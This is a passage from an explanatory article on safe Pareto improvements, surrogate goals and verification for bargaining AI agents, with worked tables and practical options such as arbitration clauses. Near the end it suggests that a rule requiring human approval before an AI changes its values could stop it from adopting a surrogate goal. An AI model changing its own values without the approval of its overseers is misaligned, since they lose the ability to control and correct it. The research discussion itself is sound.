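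This guarantee can prevent disasters. *Update for readers*, which summarises the result, gives the example of two powers that would both rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, so the guarantee ensures they avoid annihilation. But it doesn't help in an ordinary sale. The efficient outcome the car's owner likes least is a sale at $5,000, which leaves the owner no better off than no sale.

DiGiovanni also acknowledges a gap in the proof, which is that the published program offers its fallback too freely and so gives counterparts a reason to bargain harder. Offering the fallback only to counterparts that don't bargain harder may solve the problem, but the researchers haven't confirmed this yet.

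### Would safer conflict lead to tougher demands?

A principal that knows failed talks will be harmless may choose a tougher agent. In the desert example, suppose one government secretly appoints a commission that always demands the desert, while the other government's commission still demands it a quarter of the time.

| | Hardliner's country | Other country |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commissions, with armies | 0.75 | 0.75 |
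| Ordinary commissions, without armies | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One hardline commission, with armies | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| One hardline commission, without armies | 1.75 | 0.25 |

With armies, the first government would gain nothing by appointing a hardliner, but without them it would gain 0.75 and leave the other country worse off than before the agreement. The agreement is safe only if it doesn't affect whom the governments appoint.

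DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that could rule out exploitation. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins the arrangement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't join. An agent that demands 60% from every counterpart meets the first condition. But it violates the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the counterpart wouldn't join and that it would therefore have no protection from a costly conflict.

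Researchers haven't settled whether the second condition is necessary, and a company could easily violate it by accident. If the company keeps whichever version of its agent earns the most, and the agent now loses little when talks fail, the company will tend to select versions that bargain harder.

### Can agents check each other's policies?

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that programs can read each other's code exactly. But a counterpart couldn't learn what a language model would have demanded under different rules by reading its weights. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that even proving a representative has adopted different goals seems to require a lot of insight into how it makes decisions. DiGiovanni hopes that surrogate goals might make verification easier, because a counterpart could perhaps confirm the change of goal without needing to know how the agent would have bargained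 otherwise.

A platform trusted by both sides could help by running both agents, hiding the fallback from them, and repeating the talks with no fallback to see whether their demands change. *AI Mediators* (2026) argues more generally that mediation should shape the design of AI agents to promote social welfare, and uses automated bargaining as its practical example. But the platform can't hide the fallback from the agents' principals, who may submit tougher agents because they know about it.

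### What could a company use today?

The most practical option is an arbitration clause, which many contracts have long used to send disputes to an arbitrator instead of a court. If the arbitrator would rule roughly as the court would have, both sides keep their bargaining positions and save legal costs, much as in a simulated conflict. AI agents could negotiate such clauses without reading each other's code. Making disputes cheaper may encourage more of them, so the clause could require the loser to pay the costs.

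A company that receives threats could also experiment with scaffolding for surrogate goals, but it would have to explain the policy to the people making the threats, and they would have to believe it. Admitting that it gives in to some threats might attract new ones. Refusing to pay and calling a lawyer seems more sensible for most companies.

Current models may not be ready to arrange safe improvements themselves. DiGiovanni reports that they mostly reason poorly about them, even with a lot of explanation. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to test whether models make hasty commitments that would rule out safe improvements later. It also wants to find out which development decisions could rule them out. For example, a rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human can be reached.

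The agenda mainly addresses catastrophic conflicts between powerful AI systems, where preventing even a few failures could matter enormously. When an ordinary commercial agent refuses a final offer, its principal should still expect to lose everything it would have gained from the deal.
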